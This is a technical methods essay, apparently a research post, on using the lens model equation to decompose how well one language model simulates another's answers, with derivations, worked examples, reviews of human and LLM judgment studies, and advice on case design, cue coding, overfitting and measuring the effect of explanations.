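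In 1955, Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond correlated each psychologist's estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, and the median correlation was 0.47. It's impossible to tell from that figure alone whether the psychologists relied on the wrong features, whether they used the right ones inconsistently, or whether inkblot responses reveal little about IQ. In 1964, Hammond, Hursch and Todd published a way to split such a correlation into components, and Tucker simplified it the same year into the equation researchers still use.

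### Putting the target where the truth stood

In a simulation test, the simulator predicts what the target will answer. In the lens model, this makes the simulator the judge and its predictions the judgments, while the target's answers take the place of the truth.

Other researchers have also used somebody's decisions in place of the truth. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, a review of lens-model studies, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) mention research on conflict resolution in which the thing to be judged was other people's judgments, but they excluded it from their averages.

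In a more recent precedent, *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) compared language models with the European Court of Human Rights. A model coded 1,000 of the court's cases on the right to a fair trial using 45 yes/no features. Weller and Barkett then fitted one regression to the court's decisions and another to each of ten language models' decisions on the same cases. The similarity between a model's weights and the court's, on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini.

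Those models decided the cases themselves, so the comparison is closer to actual similarity than to simulation. No published study seems to have used the lens model to split the score of a simulator that reads a target's explanations. The method below combines established parts in a new way.

The evaluator first lists the cues, meaning measurable features of a case on which the answers may depend. For the heart patients, these might be blood pressure, cholesterol and age. The target then gives each patient a probability of heart disease, and the simulator predicts that number. Finally, the evaluator fits two regressions with the same cues:

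target's answer = weighted sum of the cues + remainder

simulator's prediction = weighted sum of the cues + remainder

The coefficients are the cue weights, which show how strongly the answers or predictions change with each cue when the other cues stay fixed. The equation is simple algebra, but reliable weights require carefully chosen cases and cues.

### Deriving the equation

Write T for the target's answers and S for the simulator's predictions, both standardised. Each regression splits them into fitted values, marked with a hat, and a remainder:

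T = T̂ + e_T

S = Ŝ + e_S

The lens model uses five correlations among these quantities:

| Symbol | Name | Correlation between |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Achievement | T and S |
| G | Matching index | T̂ and Ŝ |
| R_T | Linear predictability of the target | T and T̂ |
| R_S | Linear predictability of the simulator | S and Ŝ |
| C | Residual agreement | e_T and e_S |

The lens model equation connects them:

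r_a = G·R_T·R_S + C·√(1−R_T²)·√(1−R_S²)

To see why it holds, start with r_a. Because T and S are standardised, their correlation equals their covariance, and substituting the two sums gives four terms:

r_a = cov(T̂, Ŝ) + cov(T̂, e_S) + cov(e_T, Ŝ) + cov(e_T, e_S)

The two middle terms are zero. Least-squares regression chooses the weights that make the sum of the squared remainders as small as possible. If the simulator's remainder still tended to rise with blood pressure, a larger weight on blood pressure would make that sum smaller, so at the best weights the remainder is uncorrelated with every cue. T̂ is a weighted sum of the same cues, so it is also uncorrelated with the simulator's remainder. The other middle term is zero for the same reason.

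That leaves the first and last terms. Each is a covariance, which equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The target's variance is 1, and the fitted values T̂ account for a share R_T² of it, so their standard deviation is R_T and the remainder's is √(1−R_T²). The same holds for the simulator, and substituting these standard deviations into the two terms gives the equation.

Standardising only simplifies the algebra, and Castellan's (1973) *Comments on the "Lens Model" Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks* presents the model without it. Using the same cues in both regressions matters much more, because if cholesterol appeared only in the target's regression, the simulator's remainder could correlate with cholesterol, and therefore with T̂. Stewart's *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* extends the equation to judges with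 different sets of cues.

The equation holds exactly for yes/no answers coded as 1 and 0 if the evaluator uses ordinary least squares. But logistic regression, the usual choice for yes/no data, doesn't guarantee that the cross terms vanish.

Achievement also differs from simulation accuracy because constant errors don't affect it. If every prediction is 20 percentage points too high, r_a stays the same. Such errors can be large. In a second study, Weller and Barkett gave five models 600 loan applications, half of them good risks according to a bank's records. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of the applicants as good risks, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good risks. An evaluator should therefore report the simulator's average error next to r_a.

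### Interpreting the components

The matching index G measures agreement in cue use. It equals 1 when the fitted predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the fitted answers. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so a simulator whose weights are all half as large as the target's still has a G of 1. A negative G means that, on the whole, the simulator predicts that the target will treat signs of health as signs of disease.

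R_T and R_S measure how well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces each model's output. Researchers who study people usually call R_S "consistency", because a judge who applied the same weights every time would be perfectly predictable from the cues. The name can mislead, since a model can be perfectly consistent and still have a low R.

For example, suppose the target diagnoses heart disease only when blood pressure and cholesterol are both high. Half of the patients have high blood pressure, half have high cholesterol, and the two are unrelated. The target applies this rule consistently, but R_T is only 0.82 because no weighted sum can fully reproduce a rule that requires both conditions. If the target instead diagnosed disease when exactly one of the two was high, R_T would be zero. Random variation in the answers also lowers R, as does leaving an important cue off the list. Asking the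 same questions several times helps distinguish random variation from the other two causes.

Residual agreement, C, measures what the two models share that the weighted sums leave out. If the simulator has worked out the rule that both readings must be high and predicts every answer correctly, r_a and G are both 1, but the cue weights account for only 0.67 of the achievement. The other 0.33 comes from C, which is also 1. Here C reflects an accurate understanding of the target that a tester would miss by looking only at the weights.

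Karelaia and Hogarth write that C may differ from zero because the researcher has omitted a variable or because the judge uses the cues in a non-linear way. Either could happen with two language models that learned from similar text. Both models might give higher probabilities to men when sex isn't among the cues, or react to an alarming phrase in the case description. The simulators that Poché and colleagues tested matched many of the target's errors before seeing any of its answers. Some of that agreement could appear in C, and some could appear in G if the errors follow the listed cues.

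Sampling noise doesn't produce residual agreement on average, because the target's random choices are independent of the simulator's. If C is clearly above zero, the two models share something that the regressions don't capture. We can't tell from C what they share, or whether it was already in the simulator or came from the explanation.

The human studies suggest that C will be larger when judges can pick their own cues. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.03 when experimenters supplied the cue values and 0.13 when people had to infer them. A simulation test that presents each patient as a short table is like the first case. A test that uses a doctor's free-text notes is like the second, because both models can respond to details that the evaluator never coded.

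### An example with three cues

Suppose the evaluator constructs patients whose blood pressure, cholesterol and age are unrelated, and standardises all three. The unaided simulator makes its predictions without seeing the target's explanation. The regressions give these weights:

| Cue | Target's weight | Unaided simulator's weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
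| Cholesterol | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Sum | | | 0.47 |

Suppose also that the remainders correlate at C = 0.30. With uncorrelated, standardised cues, the square of each R is simply the sum of the squared weights:

R_T = √(0.64 + 0.09 + 0.01) = √0.74 = 0.860

R_S = √(0.09 + 0.49 + 0.04) = √0.62 = 0.787

G = 0.47 / (0.860 × 0.787) = 0.694

The achievement is then

r_a = 0.694 × 0.860 × 0.787 + 0.30 × 0.510 × 0.616 = 0.470 + 0.094 = 0.564

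About five sixths of the achievement comes from the three cues, and the rest comes from agreement that they don't capture. Cholesterol contributes 0.21, almost as much as blood pressure, although the target relies on blood pressure far more than on cholesterol. The simulator relies too heavily on cholesterol, but using it still raises achievement because the target also uses it a little.

If the simulator's cue weights were proportional to the target's, with R_S and C unchanged, G would be 1 and achievement would rise to 0.772. An explanation that corrected the simulator's cue weights could therefore help a great deal.

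A different simulator could reach the same achievement for other reasons. Give it weights of 0.6, 0.225 and 0.075, each three quarters of the target's, and a C of 0.024:

| | G | R_S | C | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided simulator | 0.694 | 0.787 | 0.30 | 0.564 |
| Simulator with proportional weights | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.024 | 0.564 |

The simulator with proportional weights already gives the three cues the correct relative importance, so explaining this to it would not improve its predictions. If its predictions vary at random, averaging several predictions for each patient would help more. A tester who saw only the two achievement scores would have no reason to treat these simulators differently.

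The unaided simulator's own regression would predict the target's answers slightly better than the simulator does. The regression's fitted values correlate with those answers at G × R_T, or 0.597, compared with 0.564 for the simulator's actual predictions. Using the regression loses the residual agreement but also removes the simulator's deviations from its own weights, which here lower the correlation overall. Psychologists use the term "bootstrapping" for replacing a person's judgments with a regression fitted to them. In Karelaia and Hogarth's review, people's regressions averaged a correlation of 0.64, against 0.55 for the people themselves.

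### When G equals the cosine of the weights

Weller and Barkett measured similarity with the cosine of the two sets of weights instead of G. The cosine divides the sum of the products by the lengths of the two weight vectors:

cosine = Σ b_T·b_S / (√Σb_T² × √Σb_S²)

where b_T and b_S are the target's and the simulator's weights. In the three-cue example this is 0.47 / (√0.74 × √0.62) = 0.694, the same as G. But the two measures are sure to agree only when the standardised cues are uncorrelated. In general,

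G = Σ_i Σ_j b_Ti·b_Sj·r_ij / (R_T × R_S)

where r_ij is the correlation between cue i and cue j. The double sum includes every pair of cues, so the target's weight on blood pressure also meets the simulator's weight on cholesterol. When different cues are uncorrelated, those mixed pairs drop out and the formula becomes the cosine.

Suppose the target uses only blood pressure and the simulator predicts its output from cholesterol alone. The cosine is 0 because they share no cue. But if the two cues correlate at 0.5, G is 0.5. Patients with high blood pressure tend to have high cholesterol, so the simulator gets some predictions right using the wrong cue. With the weights from the three-cue example and the same correlation of 0.5, G would be 0.88 and the cosine would still be 0.69.

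G is the right measure for explaining a score on the tested cases because it's the one in the equation. The cosine is a better guide to what might happen on other cases. An overseer who expects patients with high blood pressure and normal cholesterol should worry about a simulator with a high G and a low cosine, since it has probably benefited from a correlation between blood pressure and cholesterol that doesn't hold for those patients.

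Weller and Barkett's cosines are not values of G. In the loan study, they turned each category, such as a type of housing, into its own yes/no cue, and these cues necessarily correlate, since an applicant who rents can't also be an owner. Even so, the cosine had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy across models and prompts on the court cases. On the loan applications, before the models received any guidance, the cosine stayed between −0.25 and 0.06 and accuracy was close to chance.

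### Average components in human studies

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 tasks. People in these studies usually judged a fact, such as whether a job candidate would succeed, so the linear predictability of that fact takes the place of R_T.

*A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* (Kaufmann and Athanasou, 2009) found a lower average achievement of 0.42 across 29 studies with 1,032 people. Averages ranged from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professions. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) reviewed 31 studies and also corrected the averages for problems such as unreliable measurement.

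| Average | Achievement | G | Judge's linear predictability | Truth's linear predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all tasks | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, tasks without learning | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, uncorrected | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, corrected | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

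Much of the difference between 0.55 and 0.42 probably comes from practice. Karelaia and Hogarth included experiments in which people could learn the task over many trials, and without those experiments the average falls from 0.55 to 0.44.

Their average C was only 0.05, so weighted sums explain most of people's achievement. Putting the averages into the equation gives about 0.53 instead of 0.55, because the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages.

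Across the tasks, achievement correlated at 0.77 with G, 0.52 with the linear predictability of the judge and 0.40 with the linear predictability of the truth. Matching was also harder with more cues. G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more than three.

The learning experiments may also be relevant to explanations. The product of G and people's own linear predictability improved more when researchers told them how the cues related to the truth. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that learning the correct answer after each judgment helped. A simulator that reads about the target's weights is roughly like the first group, and one that sees only the target's earlier answers is closer to the second. Simulators might show the same difference, but this needs testing because language models might learn more from examples than those people did.

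The human averages are a poor guide to R_T, because cues may predict a language model's answers better than they predict real outcomes. Weller and Barkett tested how well a regression on the details of a loan application predicted each decision. The regression had a 78% chance of ranking a randomly chosen good risk above a randomly chosen bad one for the bank's records, and a 91% to 94% chance for the five language models' decisions. If targets behave like this in simulation tests, the weighted sums will account for most of their answers, leaving little room for residual agreement to affect the score. With R_T and R_S both at 0.95, even a C of 1 would add less than 0.10 to the achievement.

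### Language models that used the cues backwards

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) applied the lens model equation to language models. The models judged whether each of 300 short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Students had written 61 of the messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had written the rest. Laubrock compared several open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. He measured each judgment as the difference between the model's log probabilities for the answers "AI" and "human".

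The cues were 34 properties of the text, such as word length, readability and the use of dashes. Their correlation with authorship was 0.56 in the messages used to fit the regression but only 0.40 in messages held out. Laubrock therefore also calculated G by cross-validation, fitting both regressions to nine tenths of the messages and comparing their predictions for the remaining tenth.

After post-training, G was negative for most models: −0.61 for Qwen3, −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B, −0.57 for Apertus and −0.49 for Gemma 3 4B. Before post-training, G was already −0.53 for Qwen3 and between −0.28 and −0.04 for the other models. OLMo 2 was the exception, with a G of 0.37 after the first stage of post-training.

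Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 and Apertus systematically treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read text as signs of an AI author. But in this collection, the students' messages contained more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages, written to sound like a private group chat, contained more verbs and adverbs. Laubrock suggests that the models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of formal AI writing, but the study can't test this directly. Many of the text properties also correlate with one another, so the regressions show which properties are associated with the models' answers, but not which ones cause them.

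A negative G in a simulation test would be just as informative. A simulator that predicted at random and one that reversed the target's use of blood pressure could both score badly, but only the second would have a clearly negative G. Correcting the direction of that cue might be enough to fix the second simulator.

Laubrock's study used the truth as the criterion, however, so a negative G meant that the models were wrong about who wrote the messages. In a simulation test, the same mistake could help the simulator predict the target. If both take formal writing as a sign of AI, each can have a negative G with the truth and a high G with the other.

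Laubrock's second lens-model analysis, on 1,600 hotel reviews, shows that models can agree strongly because of a useless cue. Half of the reviews came from real guests and half from people who had never stayed at the hotel, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in each half. A review's tone was therefore unrelated to whether it was genuine. Before post-training, however, all the models tended to judge positive reviews as genuine more than negative ones, and tone accounted for 41% to 90% of the variation in each model's judgments. The average correlation between five of the models was 0.75, and it fell to 0.48 after post-training had mostly removed this bias. Before post-training, a simulator with the same bias would have predicted these models' judgments well, even though every model's accuracy was close to chance.

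## Choosing cases and cues, and estimating the weights reliably

The lens model's results depend on which cases the two models answer and which cues the regressions include. A different set of heart patients, or one extra cue, can change the weights and G even when neither model changes.

### Natural cases and factorial designs

Brunswik's followers prefer to sample cases from the setting where people make the judgment, which is called representative design. In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013) drew 20 patients from the records of 673 emergency admissions and asked 97 nurses and nursing students which were at risk of getting worse. The sample kept the natural correlations between vital signs, which made the weights hard to estimate. Six of the ten pairs of cues correlated at about 0.48 to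 0.62. The researchers had to leave the patients' level of consciousness out of the regressions because the other cues largely predicted it.

A factorial design combines every value of each feature with every value of the others, so the features are uncorrelated. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, used one to study how Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rates freelance programmers. They built 10,800 profiles that differed in skills, experience, daily rate, reputation and other features, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. The model rated all 172,800 pairs on a ten-point scale. A weighted sum of the features accounted for 90% of the variation in its ratings (R² = 0.90, or an R of about 0.95). Too little experience lowered a candidate's rating by 2.25 points, and having no track record on the platform lowered it by 1.2. Because the features varied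 independently, each of these drops is the average effect of changing that feature alone.

The disadvantage, which Hoffmann and colleagues accept, is that the profiles don't resemble the real mix of freelancers. They ruled out impossible combinations, such as a freelancer with no completed projects but a good rating. An evaluator should rule out medically impossible patients too, even though this brings back some correlation between the cues. Full factorial designs also grow quickly: ten features with three values each make 59,049 patients. A random sample of several hundred is usually enough, because the cues will still be nearly uncorrelated.

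A natural sample is better for measuring how well the simulator will predict in use, and a factorial sample is better for finding which cues each model relies on. An evaluator who can use both should take the accuracy from the natural sample and the weights from the factorial one. Combining the factorial weights with the correlations between cues in the natural sample gives an expected G for that sample. If the measured G is very different, the models probably use the cues differently on unusual patients.

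The format of the cases matters too. Yang and colleagues' participants judged the same patients on paper and then on a computerised mannequin with a bedside monitor. Average achievement fell from 0.55 on paper to 0.50 with the mannequin, and G fell from 0.72 to 0.69, although the fall in G was of borderline statistical significance. A simulator that does well with a table of readings might also do worse with a doctor's notes on the same patient.

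### Including enough disagreement

A natural sample may contain few cases where the target's answer differs from the simulator's, and those are the cases where projection fails. The evaluator can add more of them, but should then also report results for the natural mix. Suppose the two models disagree on a quarter of patients, and the evaluator raises that share to half of the sample. If the simulator correctly predicts 90% of the cases where the models agree and 40% of those where they disagree, its accuracy is 65% on the enlarged sample and 77.5% on the natural mix (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 40%).

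Reweighting can even reverse a ranking. In the loan study by Weller and Barkett, good risks made up half of the sample but 70% of the bank's original records. DeepSeek-v3.2 matched the bank's record on 52.5% of these cases and GPT-5.4-mini on 48.3%. Together with the share of applicants each model approved, these figures imply the following:

| Model | Good risks recognised | Bad risks recognised | Accuracy, balanced sample | Accuracy, original mix |
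|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 8% | 97% | 52.5% | about 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 30% | 48.3% | about 56% |

The same correction applies to samples balanced by the target's errors, like the one Poché and colleagues used.

Choosing cases by the models' answers can also distort the regressions. If a patient enters the sample because the target answered yes and the simulator answered no, that disagreement may be due to chance in a single answer. A safer approach is to run a pilot to find which kinds of patients produce disagreement, such as those with high blood pressure and normal cholesterol, then draw more patients of that kind and collect new answers. When the evaluator reweights the cases, the lens model equation holds exactly only if both regressions and every correlation use the same case weights.

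### Finding the cues

When the cases come as a table, its columns are the obvious cues, but the evaluator still has to decide how to code them. In the hiring study, the client offered €400 a day, and Gemini marked candidates down for asking for more or less than that. A regression with a single weight for the daily rate could have missed this almost entirely, because the two penalties would largely cancel out. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this by giving each rate its own coefficient. The evaluator may need to code blood pressure the same way if the target treats both very high and very low readings as dangerous.

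Someone has to turn free text into cues. For the court cases, Weller and Barkett used GPT-5.4-mini, with a codebook they derived from the case law. But GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the models they were studying, and its weights were closest to the court's. A model's decisions may look more orderly when the same model has coded the facts. The effect was probably small here, since Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost the same (0.842 against 0.844), but using a coder that is neither the target nor the simulator would rule it out.

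Coding errors can look like residual agreement. Suppose the target and the simulator both judge only by how severe the pain sounds in the notes, and they agree perfectly. If the coded severity correlates at 0.9 with the severity they judge by, R_T and R_S are both 0.9 and the cue accounts for 0.81 of the achievement. The other 0.19 falls in the residual term, as though the models shared something beyond the listed cue. Having a second coder repeat some of the cases gives a rough estimate of these errors.

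Asking the models which cues they notice is an unreliable way to draw up the list. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) measured a cue's influence on 13 language models across 500 scenarios by changing the cue while holding other relevant features fixed. Models that recognised the same evidence often relied on it to very different degrees. An evaluator can use the same method in a pilot to look for influential cues that neither model mentions.

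When nobody knows what the relevant features are, cues can be extracted from ratings of how similar each pair of items is. Izydorczyk (2022), in *Improving and Extending Models of Quantitative Judgments*, shows how to do this for complex, realistic items. Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, places similar items close together on a map and uses their coordinates as the cues. This takes many ratings, since 100 cases make 4,950 pairs. The map's axes also have no names, so the weights may mean little to an overseer. G is still usable, because rotating the map changes the weights but not the fitted values. The ratings should come from a third party, since a map based on the simulator's ratings might omit distinctions that only the target makes.

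### Correlated cues and equal weights

Correlated cues can inflate G even when the target and the simulator share no cues. If the target relies on one cue and the simulator on another, and the two cues correlate at 0.8, G is 0.8 even though the cosine between the target's and the simulator's weights is zero.

G can overstate how well two sets of weights agree, even when the cues are uncorrelated. Dawes points out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y correlate at 0.8, that correlation rises to 0.98. A simulator that swapped the importance of blood pressure and cholesterol would then have an almost perfect G.

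Dawes discovered how little exact weights can matter while studying why regressions fitted to people's judgments predict better than the people do. At first he thought the regression extracted the expert's sound principles and left out the inconsistency. He tested this by having an assistant build regressions with random weights, fixing only the direction of each cue, as he describes in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972). The table gives average correlations with the truth (Dawes and Corrigan, 1974).

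| What people predicted | People | Regressions fitted to them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon students' later ratings by staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

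Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights, and equal weights did better than both. Dawes attributes this to a "flat maximum" in accuracy, meaning that weights near the best ones predict almost as well.

In a simulation test, a high G may therefore show only that the simulator knows which way each cue points. Two judges with independent random weights of the kind Dawes used would have an average G of 0.75 with three uncorrelated cues and 0.67 with ten. If the ten cues all correlated at 0.5, the average would be about 0.95. Knowing that high blood pressure and high cholesterol are bad signs could be enough for a high score. The evaluator should calculate this benchmark for the actual cases and report it, along with the cosine, next to G.

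### Yes/no answers

Yes/no answers discard information. Suppose the target diagnoses heart disease whenever a weighted sum of the cues is above average, and that sum follows a bell curve. R_T is only 0.80 even though the target applies its weights perfectly, because a straight line can't reproduce a jump from no to yes. If the simulator predicts every answer correctly, the cues account for 0.64 of the achievement and residual agreement accounts for the other 0.36.

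Logistic regression fits yes/no answers better because it uses an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. But the two cross terms in the lens model equation may not be zero, because the fitted probabilities aren't a weighted sum of the cues. Yang and colleagues therefore used a longer equation that keeps both terms. With their averages for the paper cases, the cross terms contribute about 0.05 to achievement, compared with 0.01 from the ordinary residual term. An evaluator who uses logistic regression has to report the cross terms too.

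A simpler solution is to collect probabilities and use ordinary least squares. The evaluator can ask the target about each patient 20 times and record how often it says yes, which gives a standard error of at most 0.11. If the target's internal probabilities are available, the evaluator can read them directly, as Laubrock did. The simulator should then predict a probability too.

As Dawes explains, random error in the answers reduces all the standardised weights by the same factor on average, so the remaining noise lowers R_T but doesn't favour one cue over another. Some models also vary little between runs. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini rate every pair three times, its ratings differed between runs for only 2.48% of pairs, and never by more than a point.

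### Overfitting, cross-validation and interactions

With too few cases, a regression can fit perfectly and still get the weights wrong. Izydorczyk gives the example of imaginary flowers with three yes/no features and this price rule:

price = 1 + 2 × leaf form + 3 × petal form + 4 × petal colour

Four well-chosen flowers are enough to recover the rule exactly if their prices are recorded correctly. But suppose someone records the price of one of them, a flower with the second and third features, as €9 instead of €8. The estimated weights become 3, 4 and 5, and the constant becomes 0. This rule matches all four recorded prices, but it predicts €12 for a flower with all three features, which actually costs €10.

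The study by Yang and colleagues has a similar problem. With four cues and 20 different patients, the regressions reproduced the answers of at least half the participants almost perfectly. Yet when participants saw five of the patients a second time, their two sets of answers correlated at only about 0.78 on paper. The regressions must have been fitting some of that inconsistency. Yang and colleagues cite a guideline of 5 to 10 cases per cue but note that it may not be enough for logistic regression. Dawes recommends as many as 15 or 20 before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. With nine students per cue in the grades data, the regression's correlation with the grades fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on new students, below the 0.60 from equal weights.

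Overfitting usually makes the estimate of G too low. Suppose the target and the simulator each have a true R of 0.8, with identical weights on ten cues and unrelated remainders. The true G is 1, but the estimate will be about 0.87 with 40 cases, 0.95 with 100 and 0.99 with 400. If the remainders are correlated, the errors in the two sets of weights will be too, and the estimate of G will move towards C. The estimate can then be too high, because agreement on things outside the cue list is counted as agreement on the cues.

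Correlated cues make the individual weights less certain. With 100 cases and an R of 0.8, the standard error of a weight is about 0.06 if the cues are uncorrelated. If two cues correlate at 0.8, it rises to 0.10.

Laubrock used cross-validation, which guards against overfitting because regressions that have to predict new cases can't raise G by memorising particular ones. But the lens model equation doesn't hold exactly for such predictions, because the remainders in new cases can correlate with the cues. Ridge regression, which stabilises weights by penalising large ones, has the same drawback. An evaluator can use ordinary least squares for the exact decomposition and report the cross-validated G next to it.

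Adding interactions makes overfitting more likely because ten cues form 45 pairs. The evaluator should include the product of two cues only when there is reason to expect it to matter, and should then include it in both regressions. If both models diagnose heart disease only when blood pressure and cholesterol are both high, adding that product moves their agreement from C to G, where it belongs. Interactions had little effect in the hiring study. For example, the 2.25-point penalty for inexperience was only 0.07 points smaller for candidates with Arabic names.

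### Fitting many judges together

Lens-model researchers usually fit a separate regression for each judge. The preprint *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy* argues that this can bias G severely and proposes a hierarchical model that estimates all the judges together. In simulations, the hierarchical model gave markedly more accurate estimates of G, especially in realistic situations where the regressions omitted a cue or an interaction, or got the shape of a curved relationship wrong.

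*Hierarchical Extension of the Brunswik Lens Model*, an earlier talk by Leipold, Schnuerch and Bröder on the same idea, also reanalysed five datasets in which people had predicted which items they would remember. The hierarchical model and separate regressions gave different values of G, mainly because the hierarchical model pulled individual estimates towards the group average. Leipold and colleagues concluded that separate regressions overfit and that people match the cues better than researchers had thought.

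In a simple case, the hierarchical estimate of a weight is

λ × the judge's own estimate + (1 − λ) × the group average

where λ is the variance of the true weights between judges, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to sampling error. Suppose simulators' true weights on blood pressure average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one simulator's own regression gives 0.9. If the standard error is also 0.1, λ is one half and the estimate falls to 0.7. If the standard error is 0.03, it falls only to 0.87.

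Pooling may therefore be less necessary for language models than for people. In the human studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, each person made 88 judgments on average, while a model can make thousands. Pooling helps most when the evaluator has to divide a limited number of cases among many simulators and explanations. But pooling several targets may pull the estimates for an unusual target towards the others and hide the peculiarity an overseer most wants to find. A sensible compromise is to pool the simulators but fit each target separately, with enough cases to do without pooling.

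### Checking the whole procedure

Before testing real models, the evaluator can replace the target with a short program that has known weights, such as 0.8 for blood pressure, 0.3 for cholesterol and 0.1 for age, plus random noise. A second program, with weights that give a known G, replaces the simulator. Both programs answer the real cases, and the evaluator analyses their answers as planned for the models. Repeating this a few hundred times with new noise shows how far the estimates of G typically are from the true value. If the estimates are consistently around 0.87 when the true G is 1, the design needs more cases or fewer cues. If the cases are free-text notes, the programs should answer from the true features while the coder works from the notes, so that the test includes coding errors.

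To measure the uncertainty in the real results, the evaluator can resample the cases by drawing the same number of patients at random, allowing repeats, then refitting both regressions and recalculating G. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the G values give an approximate 95% interval. Each draw should keep an original case and its counterfactual together, because their answers are related.

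Adding simulators does not make up for having too few cases. Yang and colleagues' 97 participants all judged the same 20 patients, and the researchers compared every participant with the same regression of those patients' outcomes. Any chance error in that regression therefore affected every participant's G.

The last check is whether a more flexible model predicts the answers better from the same cues. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can capture interactions and curves. It accounted for 93% of the variation in Gemini's ratings, compared with 90% for the weighted sum. Even this small gap may be an overestimate, because the forest was predicting the same ratings it had learned from. Evaluators should make this comparison on held-out cases.

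Researchers should also try predicting the simulator's answers from similar cases. Izydorczyk distinguishes between people who combine cues according to a rule and people who compare a new item with examples they remember. A simulator that has seen ten of the target's earlier diagnoses might find the most similar patient and repeat the diagnosis the target gave. If a nearest-match method predicts the simulator's held-out answers much better than the weighted sum does, the cue weights poorly describe how the simulator makes its predictions.

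## Finding which cue weights the explanation changed

Once an evaluator can estimate a simulator's cue weights reliably, they can use the same regressions to measure how an explanation changes those weights. The simulator predicts the same patients three times: with no explanation, with a substitute explanation that another model wrote for the same answer, and with the target's own explanation. The evaluator fits a separate regression to each set of predictions. The target's answers stay the same, so they need only one regression.

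### Three fits of one simulator

In the example with three cues, the target relies mainly on blood pressure and the unaided simulator relies too heavily on cholesterol. Suppose the two explanations change the simulator's weights as follows, while residual agreement stays at 0.30:

| | Target | No explanation | Substitute | Target's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
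| Cholesterol | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| G | | 0.694 | 0.870 | 0.987 |
| R_S | | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.812 |
| r_a | | 0.564 | 0.688 | 0.779 |

Both explanations move the simulator's weights towards the target's, but with the substitute the simulator still gives cholesterol more weight than blood pressure. This matters most for patients whose readings conflict. For a man of average age whose blood pressure is one standard deviation below average and whose cholesterol is one above, the target's weights put the probability of heart disease 0.5 standard deviations below its average. The simulator's weights put it 0.4 above without an explanation and 0.1 above with the substitute, but 0.3 below with the target's explanation.

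A simulator that gave all three cues equal weight would have a G of 0.805 with this target, so the instruction "consider blood pressure, cholesterol and age equally" could produce more than half of the substitute's improvement in G. An evaluator could test that instruction as a fourth condition.

Small changes in weights may be noise. With 400 patients, the standard error of the change in one of the simulator's weights is about 0.04, or less if the simulator's remainders are similar in the two conditions. The changes of 0.2 in the weights on blood pressure and cholesterol are therefore well established, but the drop in the weight on age from 0.15 to 0.10 isn't. When resampling patients to get an interval for these changes, the evaluator should keep each patient's three predictions together.

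In a real test, each prediction comes with the explanation of a different original case. One explanation may focus on blood pressure and another on age, so the fitted weights describe the average effect of many explanations. The simulator also sees the target's answer to the original case, so the evaluator should add that answer as a cue in every regression. If an explanation affects predictions mainly by supporting the original answer, the weight on that answer will rise and the weights on the medical cues will hardly change.

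### Splitting the gain by who could have written the explanation

Achievement rises by 0.215, from 0.564 to 0.779. The substitute alone raises it by 0.123, and the target's own explanation adds 0.091 (the parts don't sum exactly to the total because of rounding). So a model with no information about the target could have supplied 57% of the gain.

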